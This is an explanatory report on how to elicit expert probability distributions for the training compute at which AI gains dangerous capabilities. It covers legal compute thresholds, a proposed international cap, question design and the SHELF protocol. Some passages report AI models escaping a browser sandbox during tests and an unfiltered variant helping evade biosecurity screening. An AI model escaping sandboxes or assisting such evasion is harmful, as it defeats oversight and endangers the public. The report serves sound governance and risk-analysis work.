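# Asking experts how much training compute makes AI dangerous: structured elicitation methods and their limits

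## Why a compute cap needs expert judgment

Structured expert elicitation is a documented procedure for turning experts' knowledge into probability distributions. Risk analysts use it when a decision depends on a quantity that nobody can measure in time. Proposals for an international cap on AI training compute depend on such a quantity. A cap would prohibit training any AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation, to stop training short of the scale at which models become dangerous. Negotiators would need some idea of where that scale lies to set the cap.

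Setting a compute cap requires a figure for the danger-onset compute, which is the smallest training compute at which a model would have a specified dangerous capability, given stated algorithms and conditions. The capability might be helping a novice build a biological weapon, or doing AI research without people. Each capability would have its own figure, so the answer depends heavily on how the question is worded.

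### Operations, quantiles and calibration

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A thousand chips that each perform 10^15 operations a second reach 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a law journal article, likens training compute to the distance a car has travelled; operations per second would be the car's speed.

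No agreed standard exists for which training compute to count. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, recommend counting only pre-training, the large first run on broad data, because measuring again after every later adjustment would be impractical. The European Union's rules also count fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic data. A developer that uses a lot of compute after pre-training could therefore exceed a limit under the EU's count but not under Heim and Koessler's.

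An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so 10^26 FLOP is one order of magnitude above 10^25. Heim and Koessler estimated that, as of 2024, training compute was growing about fourfold a year, which adds an order of magnitude every twenty months. Frontier scale, the training compute of the largest models so far, is therefore a reference point that changes quickly.

A quantile is a value that the true figure has a stated chance of falling below, in the expert's judgment. If an expert's 10% quantile for danger-onset compute is 10^25 FLOP, the expert thinks there is a 10% chance that danger begins below that amount. The 50% quantile is the median. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. If a well-calibrated expert gives a hundred 90% intervals, about ninety should contain the true value. An expert whose intervals contain it only sixty times has been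 overconfident.

### Why count operations at all

*Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), November 2025) points out that people learn a model's capabilities only after training it, when containing it may already be impossible. A cap defined by capabilities, though possible in principle, might therefore take effect too late. A developer can work out training compute before the run starts, so Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that developers notify the regulator when they commit resources to pre-training. Inspectors can also check the figure by monitoring the chips.

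This head start comes with less precision. More compute lowers a model's prediction error, or loss, fairly smoothly, but capabilities improve less regularly. In the law journal article's example, early versions of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and then performance jumped at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers attribute such jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual improvement. They may be right, but all-or-nothing scoring is still the measure that matters for many dangers.

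Better algorithms also reduce the amount of compute needed to make AI dangerous. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites research finding that algorithmic improvements are equivalent to doubling the compute budget every nine months. MIRI cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year, and adds that newer data suggest a faster fall. Even at the threefold rate, the requirement falls tenfold in a little over two years. Any estimate of how much compute makes AI dangerous therefore needs a date or an assumption about algorithmic progress.

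### The thresholds already in law

Lawmakers have written compute thresholds into several statutes, where exceeding the threshold brings extra duties but no prohibition. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. The Act was amended in 2026, but the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, still has that figure. The article also requires the Commission to amend the threshold when changes in technology make this necessary.

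The European Commission's *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, explains the reasoning behind the figure. It treats compute as an approximation for capability and describes the figure as an "initial threshold". It defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The EU threshold is therefore designed to identify the leading models at any given time, which could be harmless or well past the point of danger.

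The argument over updating the EU threshold has also had little to do with danger. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms. Experts including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision, together with a way to rebut the presumption. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported that by April 2026 observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months, and the Commission had still not committed to changing it. Enforcement began that August, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, with updates to October 2026).

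The American threshold of 10^26 operations has moved from federal to state law. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 tied reporting requirements to it, and President Trump revoked the order on entering office. California then used the same number in SB 53, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California’s SB 53* (2026). New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025 and aligned it with California's law in March 2026, according to IAPP's *The new frontier*. Illinois became the third state with such a law, and its thresholds closely track the other two, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier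 AI Safety Law* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the Illinois law was signed on 6 July 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### A ban at 10^24

MIRI's draft agreement, which aims to halt the development of superintelligence until someone can do it safely, would prohibit training runs above 10^24 FLOP, one order of magnitude below the European threshold and two below the American one. Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, would have a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would have to be declared, approved in advance and monitored. People could keep using models that predate the agreement. In November 2025 MIRI estimated that a 10^24 FLOP run would cost around a million dollars, and noted that two near-frontier models, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, had taken roughly four and five times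 that much compute, respectively.

The compute cap is not based on an estimate of how much compute makes AI dangerous. MIRI's team says "nobody knows" how many FLOP it takes to train a superintelligence, an automated AI researcher or any other notable dangerous system. Scaling laws, the fitted curves that relate compute to loss, are not enough to determine this because loss is notoriously hard to translate into real-world capability. The curves also assume fixed algorithms and data, but both are improving quickly.

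The cap therefore rests mostly on caution. MIRI compares the world to a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead, has almost no idea how far off it is, and ought to brake. The team believed that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense, but thought they might be close. AI companies had begun to say that they could not rule out substantial help to novices with biological and chemical weapons, and there was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up AI development inside the companies. As a precaution, the cap would keep new models below the existing frontier. The team's belief that the frontier was still safe dates from November 2025, and a year of progress has passed since.

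Practical considerations also affected the choice of limits. The team expected one or two years to pass before any agreement took effect, during which a 10^24 model would become more capable. Higher limits are easier to enforce, because a training run on 100,000 chips is far more noticeable than one on 1,000, but MIRI gave this little weight. The proposal would monitor clusters of 16 or more Nvidia H100 chips, and a 16-chip cluster would need 730 days to reach 10^24. The lower limit of 10^22 is high enough that hobbyists should not cross it by accident.

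MIRI calls the 10^24 FLOP cap a gamble that this much compute, with the algorithms and data available before the agreement, is too little for a superintelligence. This is a defensible way to choose a number under deep ignorance, but it gives negotiators no way to estimate how much riskier a cap of 10^25 would be, or how much safer 10^23 would be, and those are the alternatives they would be negotiating over. A probability distribution for the amount of compute at which AI becomes dangerous would give the chance that each cap is too high, though how large a chance to accept would remain a political choice.

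### What experts have said about compute thresholds

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), the OECD and Oxford have surveyed experts on thresholds, though on a different question. For *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts in autumn 2024, 268 from the OECD's network of AI experts and 111 AI researchers from outside it. Of these, 166 took part. They rated 98 statements on a five-point scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), or answered "I don't know". They could skip any question, and the number answering fell from about 160 on the first statements to fewer than 115 on the last. The mean scores on training compute were as follows.

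| Statement, shortened | Mean score |
|---|---|
| Compute alone should not determine whether a system poses unacceptable risk | 1.20 |
| A company that exceeds a compute threshold should carry out more risk assessments | 0.97 |
| It should notify an independent public body | 0.79 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need further scrutiny | 0.68 |
| A company that exceeds a compute threshold should notify the government | 0.65 |
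| Scaling laws should inform compute thresholds | 0.31 |
| Some thresholds should be in terms of training compute | 0.28 |
| There should be at least two tiers of compute threshold | 0.24 |
| There should be a single compute threshold | −0.53 |

Experts were more willing to use compute to decide which models need a closer look than to judge a model by its compute alone. They disagreed more about whether some thresholds should be set in terms of compute than about any of the other 97 statements (standard deviation 0.97). Many also had no view on how many compute thresholds there should be. When asked whether there should be at least two tiers, 13.7% answered "I don't know" and a further 24.2% neither agreed nor disagreed. When asked about having just one tier, 12.4% answered "I don't know". These were the two highest shares of "I don't know" answers in the survey.

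Private-sector participants also gave a lower average score than everyone else to using compute to identify systems for further scrutiny (−0.167 versus 0.788). The printed confidence interval for this gap of 0.955 must be wrong, because it runs from 0.148 to 0.43, ignoring the minus signs, and so excludes the gap itself. The 0.148 was probably meant to be 1.48. Only about a fifth of participants worked in the private sector, so their average comes from a small group. The gap still matters for choosing a panel on danger-onset compute, because many of the people who know most about large training runs work for companies that a cap would bind. Participants gave their second-highest score in the survey, 1.54, to the statement that conflicts of interest can influence how thresholds are set.

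A parallel public consultation drew 45 people. Twenty-five called compute an imperfect proxy for risk, 19 valued it as a proxy for capability that regulators can use before development and deployment, and 14 warned that compute figures quickly go out of date. Twenty-six wanted compute thresholds only alongside other kinds of threshold, while three thought compute was enough by itself and four strongly opposed using it.

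None of the 98 statements required a figure in FLOP. The closest one proposed basing compute thresholds on the compute used for existing models, which takes frontier scale as the starting point. The survey records which kinds of rule experts favour, though Schuett and colleagues caution that its questions may have implied that thresholds are desirable. Two experts who strongly agree with a compute threshold would give the same score even if one believed that danger starts at 10^25 FLOP and the other at 10^30. Participants wanted thresholds to have explicit justifications (1.42) and to account for uncertainty (1.38). A probability distribution for the amount of compute at which danger starts would help with both.

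### Four ways of asking

A non-exhaustive literature search found no published structured elicitation of how much training compute makes AI dangerous, though one may exist. For now, evidence about how such an exercise would turn out has to come from related questions. That evidence needs caution, because anyone qualified to answer already knows the legal thresholds and the rough size of the largest models, and knowing those numbers may bias their answers towards them.

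Four families of methods are available. In the SHELF protocol, a facilitator privately asks each expert for a series of quantile judgments, then helps the group agree on one distribution. In a Delphi study, experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers and reasons before revising their own. In a forecasting tournament, participants give probabilities on many questions, often after exchanging arguments, and the organisers score the forecasts as the questions resolve. In Cooke's classical model, experts also answer seed questions, whose answers the organisers know or will soon know, and experts who do better on these questions get more weight in the combined distribution.

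## Writing a question that experts can answer

All four methods start from a written question, and the obvious one, "At what compute does AI become dangerous?", is too vague to use. Decision analysts check for vagueness with a thought experiment called the clarity test. They imagine someone who knows every fact about the world, including the future, but has no expertise and is not good at guessing what people mean. The organisers need to revise the question until that person could answer it without asking for clarification.

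SmartOrg's textbook *Decision Analysis for the Professional* (2021) applies what it calls the "clairvoyance test" to a question about a company's production costs in a future year. The clairvoyant would need to know whether the costs are in today's dollars or that year's, and whether they include depreciation and fixed costs. In a real elicitation about two industrial chemicals, described in *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks*, the experts warned that misunderstood questions might have influenced the answers, and they disagreed about what counted as a policy action. Critics of the Delphi method have long complained that ambiguous questionnaires distort its results. *The use of expert elicitation in environmental health impact assessment* argues in response that good design and documentation can overcome most such faults, or at least expose them.

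Danger-onset compute is harder to define than production costs, which eventually appear in an annual report. Nobody will ever publish a figure for it, because finding it would take a long series of training runs that ended with a dangerous one. The organisers therefore have to describe an imaginary experiment and ask experts how it would turn out. *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making* recommends asking for quantities that experts might observe directly, and the result of a fully described experiment is the closest this subject allows to such a quantity.

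### Which capability, and what would show it

The question must first replace the word "dangerous" with a specific capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy on severe risks, tracks three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It also distinguishes a High from a Critical level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 means meaningful help to someone with basic technical training in making a known weapon. CB-2 means replacing the rare experts whom a team would need to develop a new one. Reaching CB-2 could take far more compute than reaching CB-1, so a panel should consider one capability at a time.

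Developers' definitions are a good starting point, but they fail the clarity test. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model can reach the Critical level in cybersecurity by finding and exploiting unknown flaws of every severity, without human intervention, in "many hardened real-world critical systems". The clairvoyant would have to ask how many systems count as "many" and which count as hardened. Organisers could name ten systems and require success against five within a month. They should also write the definition out in full, with its date, because developers revise their thresholds. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, records new thresholds for automated AI research and novel weapons.

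Experts also need to know what evidence would resolve the question, because developers' announcements mix findings with precautions. Anthropic said it would "treat" its Mythos 5 model as having CB-1 capabilities, but it judged that Mythos 5.1 did have them. OpenAI at first said only that it could not rule out the Critical level for its Astra model, and later concluded that Astra had reached it. An expert who counts precautions would give a lower compute figure than one who counts only findings.

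Surveys of a developer's own staff are weak evidence for this purpose. METR (2026), an independent evaluator, reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic used in its case about automated AI research. Anthropic's summary counted a missing response as a negative one, and METR recommended a larger sample, different framing and finer response options. METR also objected that the argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before fully automating it. A named test with a pass mark would avoid most of these problems.

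A question can pass the clarity test and still miss what its readers care about. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, forecasters estimated when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The question's wording clearly excluded the suspension, because Anthropic had already released the models, but many policymakers would surely have wanted to know about it. Organisers can catch some of these cases by testing draft questions on awkward examples. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making* lists repeated testing of this kind among the key issues in designing an elicitation.

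### Which year's algorithms

Suppose two researchers, Amara and Jonas, answer a question that gives no date for the algorithms. Both believe that the capability would take 10^27 FLOP with the methods of January 2027, and that the requirement falls threefold a year. Amara assumes the January 2027 methods and answers 10^27 FLOP. Jonas assumes a model trained in January 2031. Four years of progress divide the requirement by 3^4, or 81, so he answers about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP.

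The organisers would see a gap of nearly two orders of magnitude between two people who agree about everything. They might waste time looking for the cause in scaling laws, or average the answers into a figure that applies to no particular year. False agreement is harder to notice. If Amara and Jonas both answered 10^26 while still assuming their different dates, they would appear to agree but differ by a factor of 81.

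The draft agreement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute suggests which date to use. It would restrict algorithm research as well as compute, and monitors would probably let approved training runs use only methods that existed before the agreement. If those restrictions held, the relevant methods would be those that developers had when the agreement took effect. If research continued in secret, a later date would be more realistic. Organisers could ask about both dates and should include methods that companies have not published.

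### Whose model, with what help

Experts also need a rule for counting compute. Laws and proposals differ on what to include, and the simplest rule is to count everything that went into the finished model: pre-training, post-training and the generation of synthetic data. If a team starts from an existing model, the compute used to train that model must count too. Otherwise, a dangerous model made by training a huge existing model a little further would seem to have needed very little compute. A separate question could cover the limit on post-training.

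The question should set a separate allowance for run-time compute, the computation that a model uses while working, because a model that fails at one attempt might succeed in a thousand. MIRI notes that researchers understand the effects of post-training and run-time compute less well than those of pre-training. A cap on training compute would not limit run-time compute, so the allowance should be as large as a determined group could afford. The organisers should also list the model's tools, because an expert who pictured only a chat window would be answering a different question. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), for example, says that GPT-6 Astra can find and exploit new flaws "with the right tools and access".

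Developers who spend the same compute do not get equally good models, so "the compute at which AI becomes dangerous" could refer to the first dangerous model or a typical one. The first matters more for setting a compute cap, since one efficient developer is enough to cause the harm. But the compute needed for the first depends on how many developers try, because more attempts make a lucky success more likely. One solution is to ask experts to imagine ten equally skilled teams and estimate the smallest compute at which at least one would build a dangerous model. For a typical model, experts would estimate the compute at which five of the teams would succeed.

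The question should ask about the model without its safeguards, because a compute cap limits training and does nothing to keep safeguards in place. Including safeguards can reverse the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), but Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and Mythos is available only to approved organisations. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested several configurations of a single OpenAI model (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). An early variant without the system-level filters rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of them. An expert judging the product would have had to change their answer between the two variants, even though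 the difference lay in the safeguards.

We can now define danger-onset compute as the smallest total training compute at which at least one of ten expert teams, using the methods available on a stated date, would produce a model that passes a stated test. The model is tested with its safeguards removed and with a stated allowance of tools and run-time compute.

### "Never" and "already passed"

Some experts will think that no amount of compute would be enough, perhaps because they believe the capability needs laboratory experience or an algorithm that nobody has invented yet. If the form accepts only numbers, they have to raise their highest quantile to an absurd figure or leave out their doubt. They need a separate box for the probability of "never".

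Taken literally, "never, at any compute" covers training runs that no power grid could supply, so a ceiling on compute is useful. A ceiling of 10^35 FLOP would be nine orders of magnitude above the American reporting threshold, and training compute growing fourfold a year would take about fifteen years to rise from one to the other. "Never" then means "not at or below the ceiling". If an expert gives this a probability p, and F(c) is the chance that danger begins at or below a cap c if it begins at or below the ceiling, the chance that the cap is too high is (1 − p) × F(c). With p at 20% and F(c) at 30%, that chance is 24%. Leaving out (1 − p) would overstate it as 30%.

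The Forecasting Research Institute split a question about dates in two, asking experts whether an event would happen and, if so, when. The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage in a single event by the end of 2050. Assuming such an event happens, the median expert gave even odds that it comes by 2035. Together, the two medians imply a chance of roughly 31% by 2035.

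"Never" is also different from "I don't know". The experts on the chemicals panel could choose "very low confidence" but could not say that a question was outside their expertise. *Policy relevant Results from an Expert Elicitation on the Human Health Risks* reports that they considered this distinction very important.

Other experts will say that AI has already passed the danger point, and for some capabilities the developers agree. OpenAI announced on 1 September 2026 that Astra met the company's Critical threshold in cybersecurity. OpenAI says that in expert-led tests the model broke out of a hardened browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host computer. It says the model also combined several flaws in a hardened operating system to gain full control from an ordinary user's account. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), rates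 both of the company's November models Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry.

If an existing model has the capability, its training compute is an upper bound on the danger-onset compute, because the same capability might have been possible with much less. The bound falls as algorithms improve. At the threefold rate, a model trained with 3 × 10^26 FLOP gives a bound of 10^26 FLOP a year later. *Path to Astra* does not state the model's training compute, so the organisers would have to estimate it and include the uncertainty of that estimate in the bound.

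How low the bound goes depends on which announcements an expert accepts. OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent System Card* shows that in July 2025 the company was already treating a model as High in biology and chemistry as a precaution. An expert who takes that as proof would put the bound for that capability at a model more than a year older than GPT-6.2.

A model's failure on a test does not give a matching lower bound on the compute needed. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2. Another team might have reached CB-2 with the same compute, or the tests might have missed one of the model's abilities. The judgement is a reason to move some probability towards higher amounts of compute, and how much depends on the tests. An outside review by MCNAIR pointed out that Anthropic depended on labour-intensive human evaluations to reach its judgement.

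### One question or a chain

Instead of asking experts how much compute it would take for AI to cause a catastrophe, organisers can ask a chain of smaller questions about how compute leads to capability and how capability leads to harm. The single question fits the purpose of a cap, which is to prevent harm, but it would make each expert judge scaling, attackers and defences all at once.

SmartOrg illustrates the case for splitting a question into parts with the example of a company bidding for a contract. Marketing staff put the chance of a rival bid below $500,000 at 35%. The chance that the company's own costs would be below $300,000, a question for production staff, was 25%. The chance of both is 0.35 × 0.25, or 8.75%, and the book argues that estimating this joint figure directly would be much harder, if not impossible. Splitting the AI question into a chain would likewise let scaling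 researchers estimate the first link and specialists in biosecurity or computer security estimate the later ones. It would also show where the experts disagree.

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a simple version of the chain, in which the probability of a harmful scenario is the probability that the capability exists, times the probability of misuse if it exists, times the probability of harm if misuse occurs. The paper's own method, developed at the nonprofit SaferAI, splits cyberattacks more finely into the number of attackers, their attempts per year, the success of each tactic and the damage.

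Experts have to estimate each probability in the formula as if the previous link had already come true, which is easy to forget. Suppose lax and strict government are equally likely. Under lax government, misuse has an 80% chance and leads to harm 80% of the time; under strict government, both figures are 20%. The chance of harm is the average of 64% and 4%, which is 34%. Multiplying the average figures, 50% and 50%, gives only 25%, because it ignores that misuse happens mostly under lax government, where harm is more likely.

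Errors also multiply. If each of three estimates is three times too high, their product is 27 times too high. Independent errors would partly cancel, but an expert who overrates AI in general will probably overrate it in every estimate. High confidence is also hard to reach, because five independent claims must each be about 99% certain for all five to hold with 95% certainty. Murray and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty but believe simulation can still support confident conclusions. They repeatedly draw a value from each estimate's distribution and combine the values. This carries forward the uncertainty that experts report, but it cannot correct a mistake they all share.

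For a compute cap, it is best to ask experts directly about the first link, from training compute to real-world capability, because it is the only one that includes compute, and to ask other experts about the later links. Splitting the first link in two, from compute to benchmark scores and from scores to capability, is useful as a check. But benchmark scores, like loss, are hard to translate into real-world capability, so the split may add as much error as it removes.

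### A model question

The question below is about AI that can do AI research without people. MIRI singles out this capability because, if it spread widely, inspectors would find it harder to verify limits on algorithm research. The test requires a threefold saving in compute, roughly what the whole field achieves in a year at the slower rate MIRI gives. To limit bias, the background notes leave out legal thresholds and the size of existing models.

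> **What is the smallest training compute at which at least one of ten teams would produce a model that passes the test below?**
>
> *Teams.* Each team has the staff, data and methods of the leading AI developers on 1 January 2027, including unpublished methods. The teams work separately and may train any kind of model, including a specialised one.
>
> *Test.* Copies of the model work for one year on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with internet access and no human help. They must find a way to match gpt-oss-120B, on benchmarks fixed in advance, with at most a third of the training compute that the best method of 1 January 2027 needs. The new method may not use other models' outputs. An independent team repeats the training run to confirm the saving.
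>
> *Counting.* Include pre-training, post-training, the generation of synthetic data, and the training of any model whose weights a team builds on. Exclude abandoned experiments and the original training of models from which a team takes only outputs.
>
> *Safeguards.* The model has no filters and does not refuse requests.
>
> *Background.* In September 2026 Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be well below its human researchers and engineers. In November 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra High for AI self-improvement, its first externally released model at that level. One published estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year; newer data suggest a faster fall.
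>
> *Answers.*
>
> 1. What is the probability that a model in existence on 1 January 2027 would pass?
> 2. What is the probability that no model would pass at any training compute up to 10^35 FLOP?
> 3. Assume that some model would pass at or below 10^35 FLOP. Give your 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles for the smallest training compute, as log10 FLOP to one decimal place. (To show the format only: 12.3 means 10^12.3, or about 2 × 10^12.)
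> 4. What are your main reasons, and what evidence would change your answer most?
>
> For any item you may choose "outside my expertise". The organisers will report blanks separately and will not count them as "no". Then please answer all four items again for the methods you expect developers to have on 1 January 2030.

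## Recording one expert's uncertainty: the SHELF protocol

The model question asks for 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles. Experts who write down the first three figures that come to mind will probably give too narrow a range, because people tend to be too sure of their estimates. The Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF) is a set of steps meant to slow experts down and make them consider extreme values first. The statisticians Tony O'Hagan and Jeremy Oakley announced the first version in 2008. O'Hagan recalls in *Academic pages* that there was then almost no training material for people who wanted to run an elicitation. SHELF has since become common in medicine. *Comparing Methods of Expert Elicitation for Treatment Effect or Borrowing Parameters* (2025) found that over half of the clinical-trial elicitations it reviewed used some version of it.

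### Before the first number

*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) advises that a SHELF workshop works best with about four to eight experts. They should be willing to listen, and none should be likely to defer to another. An eminent expert with fixed views can send a written submission instead of attending. On a panel about danger-onset compute, this advice would rule out inviting a research director together with a junior colleague from the same company.

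The organisers collect the relevant evidence in a dossier, and the experts read a draft and add what is missing. People give too much weight to recent evidence and to their own work, and a shared dossier helps them consider the rest. For danger-onset compute, it would contain scaling studies, estimates of algorithmic progress, and capability tests of existing models with their training compute. The example question left out the size of existing models to limit bias, so the organisers would have to weigh the risk of biasing the experts with these figures against the risk that they overlook relevant evidence.

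Experts also need practice, because few of them have ever stated a quantile. In 2014 O'Hagan ran a workshop, for a project commissioned by the UK Department of Health, in which five experts estimated how the rate of long-term illness among people aged 85 and over would change by 2035. They spent the morning on training, a practice exercise and the dossier, and began the first real question at 14:15. The European Food Safety Authority once tried to train experts by email instead, but their answers showed that they had either not read or not understood the instructions.

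### Limits first, then the middle

Each expert first privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values. The facilitator then asks the expert to imagine a report that the true value lies just outside these limits. If the expert would not assume the report was mistaken, the limits are too narrow.

Leila, an invented expert, is answering the model question. She writes down limits of 10^24 and 10^31 FLOP. The facilitator asks how she would react if a team reported success at 10^23.8. Leila remembers that the teams may train a specialised model, decides she would believe the report, and reduces her lower limit to 10^23.

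Some experts may object that they know too little about danger-onset compute to give limits. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (Kutej and Rass, 2026) describes a state of ignorance in which neither a probability distribution nor a plausible range is meaningful. But an expert who would be astonished by an answer of 10^15 FLOP knows something, and can express how little by setting very wide limits.

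Leila next gives her median, 10^27 FLOP, and then her quartiles, the 25% and 75% quantiles, as 10^26 and 10^28 FLOP. The median and quartiles divide the possible values into four ranges that she should consider equally likely. She can check this by asking herself whether she would rather bet on one range than another.

O'Hagan defends this order by arguing that people who start from a best guess tend to stay too close to it. If someone has just considered both extremes, the low figure biases their median downward and the high figure biases it upward, and the two effects should roughly cancel. Leila also supplies every figure herself, so the facilitator does not influence her by suggesting a number.

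He prefers quartiles to the 5% and 95% quantiles because people find small probabilities hard to judge. In a small experiment, he asked trainees to imagine driving a customer to Heathrow airport and to give an upper bound for the journey time. Some had to be 95% confident in their first bound and others "almost sure", but the first bounds averaged about 90 minutes in both groups. A SHELF facilitator would therefore replace the 10% and 90% quantiles in the model question with quartiles.

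Experts can instead record their private answers as tertiles, the two points that divide the possible values into three equally likely ranges; Leila's would be about 10^26.4 and 10^27.6. Or they can use the roulette method, in which they spread chips over about ten bins that cover the plausible range. An expert who puts three chips in one bin and one in the next thinks the first is three times as likely to contain the answer.

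Roulette is easy to learn, but the choice of bins can affect the answer. O'Hagan asked trainees how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. They gave "less than 60" an average probability of 7.7% when it was a single bin, and 10.4% when he split it in two. The sample was small, but the same effect might make a 10^25 FLOP compute cap look riskier if the bin below 10^25 were split. On the other hand, *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (Haran, Moore and Morewedge, 2010) found that spreading probability over bins worked better than asking for a 90% interval, however wide the bins were. SHELF's guidance recommends quartiles or tertiles, but roulette seems a reasonable second choice if the bins are all one order of magnitude wide.

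### What the curve implies

The facilitator now fits a curve to Leila's answers and shows her what it implies. Her quartiles are equally far from her median in log10 FLOP, so a normal curve on that scale fits all three figures. A normal curve's quartiles lie 0.674 standard deviations from its median, and Leila's lie one order of magnitude from hers, so one standard deviation is 1/0.674, or about 1.48, orders of magnitude. A cap of 10^25 FLOP is two orders of magnitude below her median, or 1.35 standard deviations, so the curve gives about a 9% chance that danger begins below it. For 10^24 FLOP the chance is about 2%.

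Leila had not thought about either figure. A 2% chance of danger below 10^24 seems too low to her, because she has just decided that success below that level would not astonish her. The curve also gives only a 2% chance that the requirement is above 10^30. That seems too low as well, because she thinks a year of research without help might need skills that improve very slowly with more compute. She moves her quartiles outwards to 10^25.8 and 10^28.2, which raises the chance of danger below 10^24 to about 5%, and below 10^25 to 13%.

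The shape of the curve matters too. A Student-t curve with three degrees of freedom, which has heavier tails than a normal curve, also passes exactly through Leila's original answers.

| Leila's quartiles | Curve | Chance below 10^24 | Chance below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 and 10^28 | Normal | 2% | 9% |
| 10^26 and 10^28 | Student-t | 5% | 11% |
| 10^25.8 and 10^28.2 | Normal | 5% | 13% |

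This is a weakness of quartiles for setting a compute cap. Experts find the middle of a distribution easier to judge, but negotiators care about the lower tail, where the choice of curve can more than double the answer. Facilitators should show experts several curves and ask which tail they believe. These figures also leave out the chance of "never". If Leila puts that chance at 10%, her 13% becomes about 12%.

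### Reaching a group distribution

Once the private answers are final, the facilitator reveals them all and asks the experts to explain their differences, referring to the dossier where possible. Suppose another invented expert, Tomás, has a median of 10^30. The facilitator would first check that he and Leila have read the question the same way. In *Improving expert forecasts in reliability*, an Australian study of aircraft losses by Hemming, Armstrong and colleagues, discussion showed that several questions were ambiguous. The organisers split one in two because both readings were valid.

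If the disagreement is real, the facilitator asks the group what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing the private answers and hearing the discussion. This imaginary observer would see some merit in every expert's view but find some arguments more persuasive than others. The experts can therefore agree on the observer's distribution while keeping their own opinions.

O'Hagan recommends a different kind of question at this stage, because experts who have just compared medians tend to haggle over a compromise. The facilitator picks three values, perhaps 10^26.5, 10^28 and 10^30 FLOP, and asks what probability the observer would give to the true figure being below each. The true figure should have about a 20–30% chance of being below the lowest value and about a 20–30% chance of being above the highest. The middle value should be slightly off-centre, so that experts can't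 simply answer 50% without thinking. The facilitator then fits a curve to the group's probabilities, which the experts can revise after seeing what the curve implies.

A single smooth curve can misrepresent a panel with two camps. If half the experts expect danger near 10^26 and half near 10^31, a normal curve would peak between them, at a figure that nobody finds likely. The "extension method" in version 4 of SHELF could help. It asks experts to judge one quantity for given values of another. They might first estimate how much a tenfold increase in compute lengthens the projects that AI can complete alone, then estimate the compute at which danger begins if that effect is small and if it is large. Combining these estimates could produce a distribution with two peaks.

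The facilitator also watches for false agreement. If the group's distribution is much narrower than the spread of private answers, and no argument explains the change, the experts may have been seeking consensus. In the 2014 workshop, the group gave a 20% chance that the illness rate would rise by more than 4%, although only one expert had privately put that chance below 25%. O'Hagan recalls that he questioned the figure and that the experts had reasons for it, but the written record doesn't include them. He concedes readers will rightly wonder whether the figure is defensible.

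### Four questions instead of a workshop

Organisers who cannot hold a workshop can email experts a shorter alternative, the four-step question. Experts give the lowest plausible value, the highest plausible value and a best guess. They then say how confident they are, from 50% to 100%, that the true value lies between those limits. The order of the steps resembles SHELF's, but the experts choose the confidence level themselves.

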